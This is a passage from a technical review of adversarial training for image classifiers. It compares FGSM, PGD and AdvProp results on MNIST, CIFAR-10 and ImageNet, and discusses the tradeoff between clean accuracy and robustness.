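But the larger network is a weak baseline, because without adversarial training it did worse than the smaller one. A developer without adversarial training who wanted the lowest clean error would have chosen the smaller network, which made 94 errors. The difference between 94 and 78 errors is 1.2 standard deviations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adversarial training reduces overfitting in a network that is too large for its data. It is weaker evidence that the best network with adversarial training beats the best one without. Goodfellow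 and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the new stopping rule from that of the training objective.

Goodfellow et al. described their error rate of 0.782% as the best published result on this version of MNIST, but added that it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% achieved by a deep Boltzmann machine fine-tuned with dropout. A deep Boltzmann machine is a network that first learns to model the images without labels.

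### Would random noise have done as well?

As noise controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images in which every pixel moved up or down by ε at random, and another on images in which each pixel moved by a random amount between −ε and ε. The random noise gave practically no protection against the attack. The FGSM error was 86.2% for the first network and 90.4% for the second, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

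In the example with 100 inputs, random changes shift the margin by about 0.25 in either direction, so training on them almost never exposes a network to a shift near the worst case of 2.5. A shift that large would require all 100 random signs to line up, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100. Noise also often makes an image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to searching all the noisy versions of an image for the hardest ones and training only on those.

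Goodfellow et al. published only the error under attack for these controls, not the error on clean digits. Their summary still lists noise among the simpler regularisers that failed to reproduce the effect. The controls settle the question of robustness to FGSM, but they don't show whether noise would have lowered the clean error as much as adversarial training did.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used five methods to train a fully connected ReLU network with four hidden layers on MNIST. They tuned each method on a validation set and repeated the training with different seeds.

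| Training | Clean error | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.11% | 0.06 |
| Random perturbation | 0.84% | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm (as in FGSM) | 0.79% | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 0.71% | 0.03 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64% | 0.05 |

Random perturbations removed 27 errors per 10,000 digits and FGSM-style perturbations removed 32. The difference of 5 errors is far below one standard deviation, which is about 13 errors. On this evidence, most of FGSM's benefit to clean accuracy on MNIST came from perturbing the images at all rather than from choosing the worst direction.

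The comparison is imperfect because the random version's loss penalised changes in the network's output probabilities, as virtual adversarial training does, whereas the FGSM version's loss used the correct labels. The proper comparison is between the random version and virtual adversarial training, which differ by 20 errors, or 1.6 standard deviations. The variation between runs is too small to explain this gap, but the choice of test images might. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network with dropout had a clean error of 6.67% when trained without perturbations, 6.30% with random ones and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones.

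Miyato and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial perturbations might regularise better than random ones. Random directions vary from step to step, which makes the training signal noisier. Random perturbations also smooth the model equally in all directions, while adversarial ones act on the direction in which its output changes most. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, similarly suggests that a network that must tolerate noise in every direction may have less capacity left for the few directions in which its decision boundary is very close.

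Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on inputs that don't resemble any digit. A normally trained maxout network confidently classified more than 98% of random noise images as digits. They trained a network that never made this mistake and was no less accurate on clean digits, but its clean error did not fall significantly either. Correcting a network's behaviour on unnatural inputs is therefore not enough by itself to make it more accurate.

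### Resistance to the attack

Adversarial training produced a much clearer improvement under attack, cutting the maxout network's error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The adversarially trained network also resisted examples made against the original network, misclassifying 19.6% of them, so its resistance did not come only from obscuring its own gradient. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made against the adversarially trained one. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, it still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

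Averaging the predictions of several networks, another common way to improve a classifier, did little to stop the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks trained with different seeds, and an attack designed for the whole group fooled it 91.1% of the time. An attack designed for only one of the twelve fooled the group 87.9% of the time, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples exploit the quirks of a single network.

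These figures are for FGSM, the one-step attack also used in training. Later experiments on larger image datasets showed that networks trained this way can fail almost completely against multi-step attacks.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Goodfellow and colleagues got better results from perturbing only the input, contrary to Szegedy et al.'s finding, and attributed the difference to the type of unit. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs have fixed upper and lower limits. The outputs of a maxout unit have no upper limit, so a network can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters.

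In a model whose outputs level off, perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried rotating the vector of hidden outputs in a maxout network, because the change a rotation makes grows in proportion to the size of the outputs. The network trained successfully, but rotation regularised it much less than additive perturbations of the input did.

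Goodfellow et al. advised against perturbing the last hidden layer. Only a linear layer and a conversion to probabilities follow it, and these are too simple to learn to resist the attack, so the model underfits. Logistic regression has the same limitation. A linear model cannot stay nearly constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples, whereas a network with at least one sufficiently large hidden layer can in principle do both.

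### Gradient penalties in other networks

Lyu and colleagues argued that the maximum norm was an arbitrary choice and tested a Euclidean version on the same kind of maxout network. The Euclidean version reached a clean error of 0.78% on MNIST, compared with 0.84% for FGSM in the original architecture and 0.94% for dropout alone. They had chosen the perturbation size on a different network and did not retune it. For a convolutional maxout network, the errors were 0.45% with dropout alone, 0.41% with FGSM and 0.39% with the Euclidean version. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean version lowered the error of a small convolutional network from 12.93% to 12.28%.

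All of these changes are in the right direction, but none reaches two standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues also list a ReLU network with dropout and ordinary Gaussian noise at 0.85% error, almost the same as the 0.84% from FGSM.

The evidence is stronger for networks without dropout. Ororbia and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST with several penalties. The last column gives each network's accuracy on FGSM examples generated against it at ε = 0.1.

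| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.99% | 10.83% |
| L1 weight decay | 98.41% | 30.05% |
| L1 norm of the input gradient | 98.83% | 83.74% |

The gradient penalty reduced clean errors from 201 to 117, a difference of 4.7 standard deviations. The network trained with it also made 42 fewer errors than the one trained with L1 weight decay, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations. Part of that second gap may come from tuning, because the gradient penalty has an extra setting, and some combinations gave an accuracy of only 98.0%. The experiment had no noise control. It shows that L1 weight decay can improve clean accuracy on MNIST without dropout, even though Goodfellow and colleagues found no benefit from it in their maxout networks.

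Nøkland also left out dropout, and trained on FGSM examples alone instead of mixing them with clean images. With ε = 0.08, a ReLU network with two layers of 800 units reached an average error of 0.78% on clean MNIST images over five runs. Nøkland compared this with 1.40% for ordinary training, a difference of more than four standard deviations. However, the comparison is weaker because the 1.40% came from another research group's network and because Nøkland had used the test set in early experiments before switching to a validation set.

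For CIFAR-10, Nøkland also trained the baselines, and the results were mixed. The table gives a convolutional network's clean error, averaged over five runs, for two ways of preparing the images. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels, while simple scaling only standardises their mean and spread.

| Training | Whitened images | Simply scaled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.50% | 15.65% |
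| Dropout | 12.97% | 15.95% |
| FGSM examples | 13.62% | 17.09% |
| Dropout and FGSM examples | 12.55% | 16.00% |

Nøkland found that adversarial training helped or harmed clean accuracy on the same photographs depending on how the pixels were prepared. On whitened images, it lowered the error by 0.9 percentage points, though dropout lowered it more. On images that were only scaled, it raised the error by 1.4 points, about 2.5 standard deviations.

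## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images

The gains in clean accuracy on MNIST did not carry over to harder image collections. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that training on one-step adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, training against a stronger, many-step attack lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points but made the network much more resistant to many-step attacks, which one-step training had not done. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable or would disappear with enough training data.

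### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines. Each machine took 32 images at a time and replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions. An adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one in the loss, so the adversarial half made up 23% of the total weight. The perturbation size varied at random from 0 to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, because networks trained at a single size were robust only to perturbations of that size.

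The network used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and spread over the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important for every batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. (AdvProp, a later method, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by normalising the two kinds separately.)

Their main attack was a variant of the fast gradient sign method that doesn't use the correct label. It takes one step towards the label l that the network considers least likely:

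x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, l)).

Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. The drop in clean accuracy amounts to 400 more errors on the 50,000 test images. The standard deviation of the difference is about 130 errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Clean accuracy also fell further as the share of adversarial images in each batch increased.

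| Adversarial images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 2 | Under attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Using four adversarial images per batch gave most of the resistance to attack without measurably lowering accuracy on ordinary images. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 lowered that accuracy by another 1.3 points and barely improved accuracy under attack.

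### Was the network underfitting?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps on a small dataset where overfitting is the main problem. Good ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their training images, so a regulariser can raise the training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error.

Their evidence that too much regularisation caused the loss is thin. A deeper network, which should underfit less, lost 0.6 points instead of 0.8, but a 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. They also switched off dropout and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. If their explanation were right, this should have recovered some clean accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by another 0.1 to 0.5 points.

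After 90,000 training steps, accuracy on clean images was 76.8% with no perturbation during training, 76.5% and 76.6% with two kinds of random noise used as controls, and 76.3% with the least-likely-label attack. On ImageNet, random noise neither improved clean accuracy nor protected against attack, whereas on MNIST it had produced most of the gain in clean accuracy that FGSM-style training did.

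### Reading the label from the perturbation

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the ordinary fast gradient sign method, it was more accurate on attacked images (88.7% at ε = 8) than on clean ones (76.6%), even though a genuine attack should not raise accuracy.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step makes a simple, predictable pattern from which a network can learn to infer the label. In their experiments the effect disappeared with attacks that took many steps or did not use the correct label, so they advised against testing robustness with FGSM.

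*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) qualifies this explanation, because it reports the same effect in attacks made without the correct labels. It argues that one-step training can change the shape of the loss around each image so that a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss. The effect could therefore occur without the network using a hidden label.

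Kurakin and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Goodfellow et al. and found that at most 79 labels in 10,000 leaked, at ε = 0.3. Leaking therefore changes the earlier 17.9% error under attack by less than a percentage point. Many-step attacks were a much harder test for the ImageNet network.

| Attack at ε = 16 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
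| 20 small steps towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 small FGSM steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |

An attack that took twenty steps within the same budget removed nearly all the benefit. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, but they gained no robustness and could not prevent a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They thought much larger networks might be necessary.

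### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from the result they wanted, a network with a low loss under every allowed perturbation, and wrote it as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst perturbation of each image for the current weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little damage. Unlike the mixed objective of 2014, this one has no separate term for clean images. If the inner maximum were small for an image, no attack within the budget could fool the network on it.

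Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for a maximum-norm budget ε:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
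4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the weights using the loss on the final image, then begin again with the next batch.

The CIFAR-10 training limited each pixel's change to ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and built each adversarial image in seven steps of size 2. Those steps could move a pixel by 14, so any change larger than 8 is cut back to 8. Each weight update takes seven extra gradient calculations, so training needs roughly eight times the usual computation.

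A one-pixel example shows why several small steps can work better than one large step. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ, for δ between 0 and 8, gives a loss of 1 + 0.3δ − 0.05δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 8, where the loss is only 0.2 and the image is easier to classify than the original. Steps of size 2 lead to δ = 2 and then δ = 4, where the slope is negative, so the next step goes back to 2. The loss at either point is 1.4, close to the maximum of 1.45 at δ = 3. A network whose loss curves like this appears robust when tested with FGSM but is still vulnerable to attacks that take smaller steps.

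Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were very close together. They inferred that no method using only gradients would find a perturbation with a much higher loss than PGD does. The experiments support this conjecture but don't rule out rare perturbations with a much higher loss.

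Danskin's theorem supports updating the weights while holding the perturbation fixed. It states that, for smooth functions, the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss at the perturbation that produces that maximum. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

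### Larger networks and the cost on CIFAR-10

Network size mattered more for adversarial training than for ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate two classes of images, but a robust boundary must also keep the small box of allowed perturbations around each image on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned the task. Training with FGSM at large ε failed differently, producing networks with poor accuracy on clean images and no resistance to PGD.

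On CIFAR-10, a standard network made ten times wider reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. The PGD-trained network made 790 more errors on 10,000 images, a difference of about 20 standard deviations. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained network. That difference is 2.8 standard deviations, in the opposite direction from the 2014 result.

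Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, and that alone might explain the lower accuracy on clean images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) by training other networks on half clean and half PGD images.

| Dataset and ε | Clean: ordinary | Clean: half PGD | Clean: all PGD | Attacked: half PGD | Attacked: all PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
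| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.29% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.51% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10, mixing clean images into training recovered part of the lost accuracy but usually reduced robustness. Even with a perturbation budget of 2/255, less than 1% of the pixel range, mixed training lowered clean accuracy by two points. On MNIST, the smallest budget gave a slight gain in accuracy, like the one Goodfellow and colleagues had reported, but the gain was only 12 fewer errors, about one standard deviation.

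### A problem in which nobody can have both

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from the data. They constructed a problem in which the most accurate classifier cannot be robust, however much training data is available.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 100 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

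Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak feature the full amount against the label changes its mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the same classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

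No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average about −0.3. It could be a clean example with label −1 and a misleading strong feature, or an attacked example with label +1, and a classifier can't tell which from the input. The features disagree in this way in only 5% of clean examples but in 95% of attacked ones.

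If a classifier follows the weak features in a share q of these disagreements, its clean accuracy is about (95 + 5q)% and its robust accuracy is about 95(1 − q)%. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for every classifier. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy, for example, can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

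They found some signs of the same mechanism in real data. A linear classifier trained normally to distinguish 5s from 7s put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training removed the weight from pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. As they let an ordinary classifier use more of these pixels, its accuracy on ordinary images rose and its robustness fell.

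The toy problem, though, rests on the strong assumption that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. People recognise photographs despite changes too faint to see, which suggests that such classifiers exist for images. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, a network that relies on such patterns would lose accuracy if adversarial training stopped it from using them.

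Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on small samples of the data, mainly on MNIST and less clearly on CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. As they added training images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This fits the regularisation account, since a network overfits most when it has few examples.

### Would more data remove the conflict?

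Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a different reason for the difficulty in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They showed that even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take many more examples than learning one that is accurate on ordinary images.

Suppose each example has 10,000 features, and each feature equals the label (1 or −1) times a fixed sign, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On new examples its margin averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of 4.1. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25 can therefore lower the margin by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which makes roughly half the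 answers wrong.

Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights and reduces their average size to 2.2. The same attack then lowers the margin by about 5,400, leaving 4,600. That is more than three standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is nearly always right even under attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this kind of problem, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the learning method.

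This result explains low robust accuracy, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) addressed that question in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, starting from the CIFAR-10 figures for training and test images.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
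| Attacked training images | not given | 100% |
| Attacked test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The PGD-trained network classified every training image correctly, with or without an attack, so underfitting can't explain its lower accuracy on ordinary test images. The rule it learned fitted the training images but generalized less well to new ones.

This drop in accuracy is surprising because the perturbed images have correct labels and so add true information. In a second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues showed how true information can make predictions worse. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many linear rules fit this example, and a common choice is the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃. Its error on a new input is x₁.

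Suppose we now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1. The rule with the smallest weights becomes y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, and its error is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 5, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 5) = 1.5. The extra example gives x₁ some of the weight it should have, but it also gives weight to x₂, which varies more and has no effect on the correct answer. With enough varied examples, the model would recover the true rule and the added error would disappear.

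The gap in clean accuracy should close with more training images if a shortage of data causes it, but remain if the conflict lies in the data itself. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between a fortieth of CIFAR-10 and all of it, with budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. On a five-hundredth of the data, about 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly better than ordinary training. Their result and that of Tsipras and colleagues may therefore describe parts of the same curve, in which adversarial training first helps, then harms, then harms less as data is added. The curve ends at 50,000 images, so it doesn't show whether the gap would reach zero with more. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that extra data can also widen the gap.

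On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training caused no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. PGD training at ε = 0.3 gave a lower clean error than ordinary training when both used small samples, and the same error when both used the full dataset. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a loss, which Raghunathan and colleagues attributed to training that had not converged and avoided by using different initial weights. These results are averages of only two runs, but they show that the optimisation can account for some of the reported loss of accuracy.

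Robust self-training is a possible remedy for the shortage of data. An ordinary network is trained on the labelled images and then used to label a large number of unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues cite an experiment, by a team that included three of them, in which this method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 62.5%. It recovered less than a third of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and part of the improvement may come from a different adversarial training objective. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in the much simpler setting of linear regression without noise.

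*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes experiments with 20 or 50 training images in which a larger training budget increased even the error under attack by motion blur or changes of lighting. With more images, adversarial training improved robust accuracy.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile them. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first successful use of many-step (PGD) adversarial training at ImageNet scale, with 53 machines.

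Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the loss of accuracy in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for ten more passes on ten-step PGD examples with ε = 0.03, about 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.8%, a drop of 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 points in 2016. The comparison is loose because the attack, the network and the length of training all differ. Accuracy also fell on images with common defects such as blur and compression, and the differences in accuracy between classes grew.

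Amerehi and Healy then added entries to each label for the alteration applied to the image, so the network also had to identify the alteration. Clean accuracy recovered to 73.3%, still 5.8 points below the starting network. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose to 67.3%, from 29.7% with standard adversarial training. That is a very large gain from changing only the labels, and it needs to be confirmed with other kinds of attack because the new labels may just have made the gradients less useful to PGD. The experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card, so its figures do not show the best clean accuracy that adversarial training could reach in 2025.

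## AdvProp: improving ImageNet accuracy with separate normalisation for adversarial images

The main large-scale result supporting the original claim is AdvProp (adversarial propagation), which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It raised the clean accuracy of a large ImageNet network from 84.5% to 85.2%, whereas adversarial training had usually lowered clean accuracy. The gain is probably real, but AdvProp needs about seven times the computation of ordinary training, and Xie and colleagues did not give the ordinary network the same amount. Later researchers extended AdvProp to vision transformers. One of their experiments has the best noise control of any image result so far, and another suggests that strong data augmentation removes most of the benefit.

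### Mixed batches and their statistics

Batch normalisation takes each output of a layer, subtracts its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training it also keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations, which it uses at test time, when images may arrive one at a time.

Suppose one output has a mean of 2 on clean images and 6 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Normalisation then turns clean outputs of 2 and 3 into −0.89 and −0.45, whereas a batch of only clean images would give 0 and 1. The difference between the two clean outputs shrinks from 1 to 0.45 because most of the spread in the mixed batch comes from the gap between clean and adversarial images.

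Xie and colleagues suspected that this mismatch was a key reason adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues had deliberately put both clean and adversarial images in every batch.

In a preliminary experiment, Xie and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images first and clean images afterwards. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. B3 trained only on adversarial images reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Switching to clean images for the last part of training raised B3's accuracy to 81.5%. B7 reached 84.8% this way, slightly above the 84.5% from ordinary training, but that difference is only about one standard deviation on 50,000 test images.

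### One training step

AdvProp trains on both kinds of image at once, but gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers for the adversarial ones. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Attack these images with PGD, running the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers. The strongest standard setting takes five steps of size 1 and allows each pixel to change by at most ε = 4, on the 0 to 255 scale.
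3. Run the clean images through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute their loss.
4. Run the adversarial images through it with the auxiliary layers and compute theirs.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The convolutional layers learn from both clean and adversarial images, but each normalisation layer handles only one kind. The auxiliary normalisation layers, which handle the adversarial images, add 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7. Xie and colleagues drop them after training, so the finished network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

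They also tested finished networks on clean images using the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% for B0 and from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7. The two sets of layers had therefore learned noticeably different normalisations, though the difference was smaller in B7, the larger network.

### Network size, attack strength and shared normalisation

The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet. In the last column, clean and adversarial images share one set of normalisation layers, as in earlier adversarial training.

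| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 4 | Shared layers, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | about 81.3% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |

For B7, the gain of 0.7 points is 350 fewer errors, or 2.8 standard deviations. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, while those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. For each network, Xie and colleagues chose the attack strength that gave the highest accuracy on the same test images, which slightly overstates AdvProp's gains. This matters little for B7, which gained at least 0.5 points at every strength they tried.

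Small networks did better with weak attacks and large ones with strong attacks. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strongly perturbed images. The regularisation account from MNIST also predicts larger gains in larger networks, since they have more capacity to overfit.

The last column weakens the case that separate normalisation explains the gain. B7 gained 0.6 points with shared layers, so separating them added only 0.1 points, or 50 images in 50,000. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to their stronger networks and smaller perturbations (Kurakin and colleagues had used ε up to 16).

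But ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, benefited from adversarial examples only with separate normalisation layers. These raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, whereas shared layers with the same small ε lowered it by 1.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the network's depth. Whether a network needs separate normalisation therefore depends on its architecture as well as its size, though Xie and colleagues did not establish why.

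Separate normalisation also improved B7 more on shifted test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the usual test images. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image while keeping the shapes.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
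| ImageNet-C (corruption error, lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A (accuracy) | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (accuracy) | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

These out-of-distribution gains are several times larger than the gain on ordinary images, and much too large to be due to the choice of test images.

Xie and colleagues then trained an even larger network, B8. AdvProp raised its ImageNet accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best published result without extra training data at the time.

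### Did ordinary training get a fair chance?

Both B7 networks trained with AutoAugment, a fixed set of alterations such as rotation and shearing that was good augmentation for 2019. With simpler preprocessing, B7 reached 84.0%. Adding AutoAugment raised this to 84.5%, adding AdvProp raised it to 84.9%, and adding both raised it to 85.2%. For B0, AutoAugment alone was better than AdvProp alone or the two together at ε = 4. Xie and colleagues did not train a control network with random perturbations in place of adversarial ones.

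AdvProp takes much more computation than ordinary training. With five attack steps, each image needs five forward and backward passes to create the adversarial image, and two more to train on the clean and adversarial images. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) compared several versions of AdvProp on ResNet-50 in *Fast AdvProp*.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Computation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 105 passes through the data | 1× | 76.2% |
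| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7× | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3× | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, 15 passes | 1× | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, 35 passes | 1× | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% |

AdvProp did far worse than ordinary training when both used the same amount of computation. This test is harsh on AdvProp, because 15 passes through the data are too few for a ResNet-50 to learn ImageNet properly. Mei and colleagues did not run the opposite comparison, with ordinary training given seven times as long, which a developer with computation to spare would want to see.

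Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, takes a single attack step, and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights. Its gain of 0.3 points on ordinary images is about one standard deviation, and ResNet-101 gained nothing. The method kept more of its benefit on corrupted images, reducing ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 58.5% to 56.4%.

Mei and colleagues also encountered a new form of label leaking. At first, their network classified 88.0% of the adversarial training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones, because batch normalisation was passing information between images in the same batch. Shuffling the images across processors before normalising them solved the problem.

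### Pyramid perturbations for vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It normalises each image separately, so it has no batch statistics to separate between clean and adversarial images. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) changed the perturbation instead.

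An object in a photograph stays recognisable after a large change in brightness, but equally large changes to individual pixels can obscure it. Herrmann and colleagues therefore added perturbations at three scales. In each colour channel, every 32 by 32 pixel square can shift as a block by up to 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, every 16 by 16 square by up to 60, and every single pixel by up to 6. They used PGD to optimise all the shifts together towards a random wrong label, which avoids label leaking.

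The network was ViT-B/16, which splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. All versions were trained with dropout and RandAugment, which randomly alters the images.

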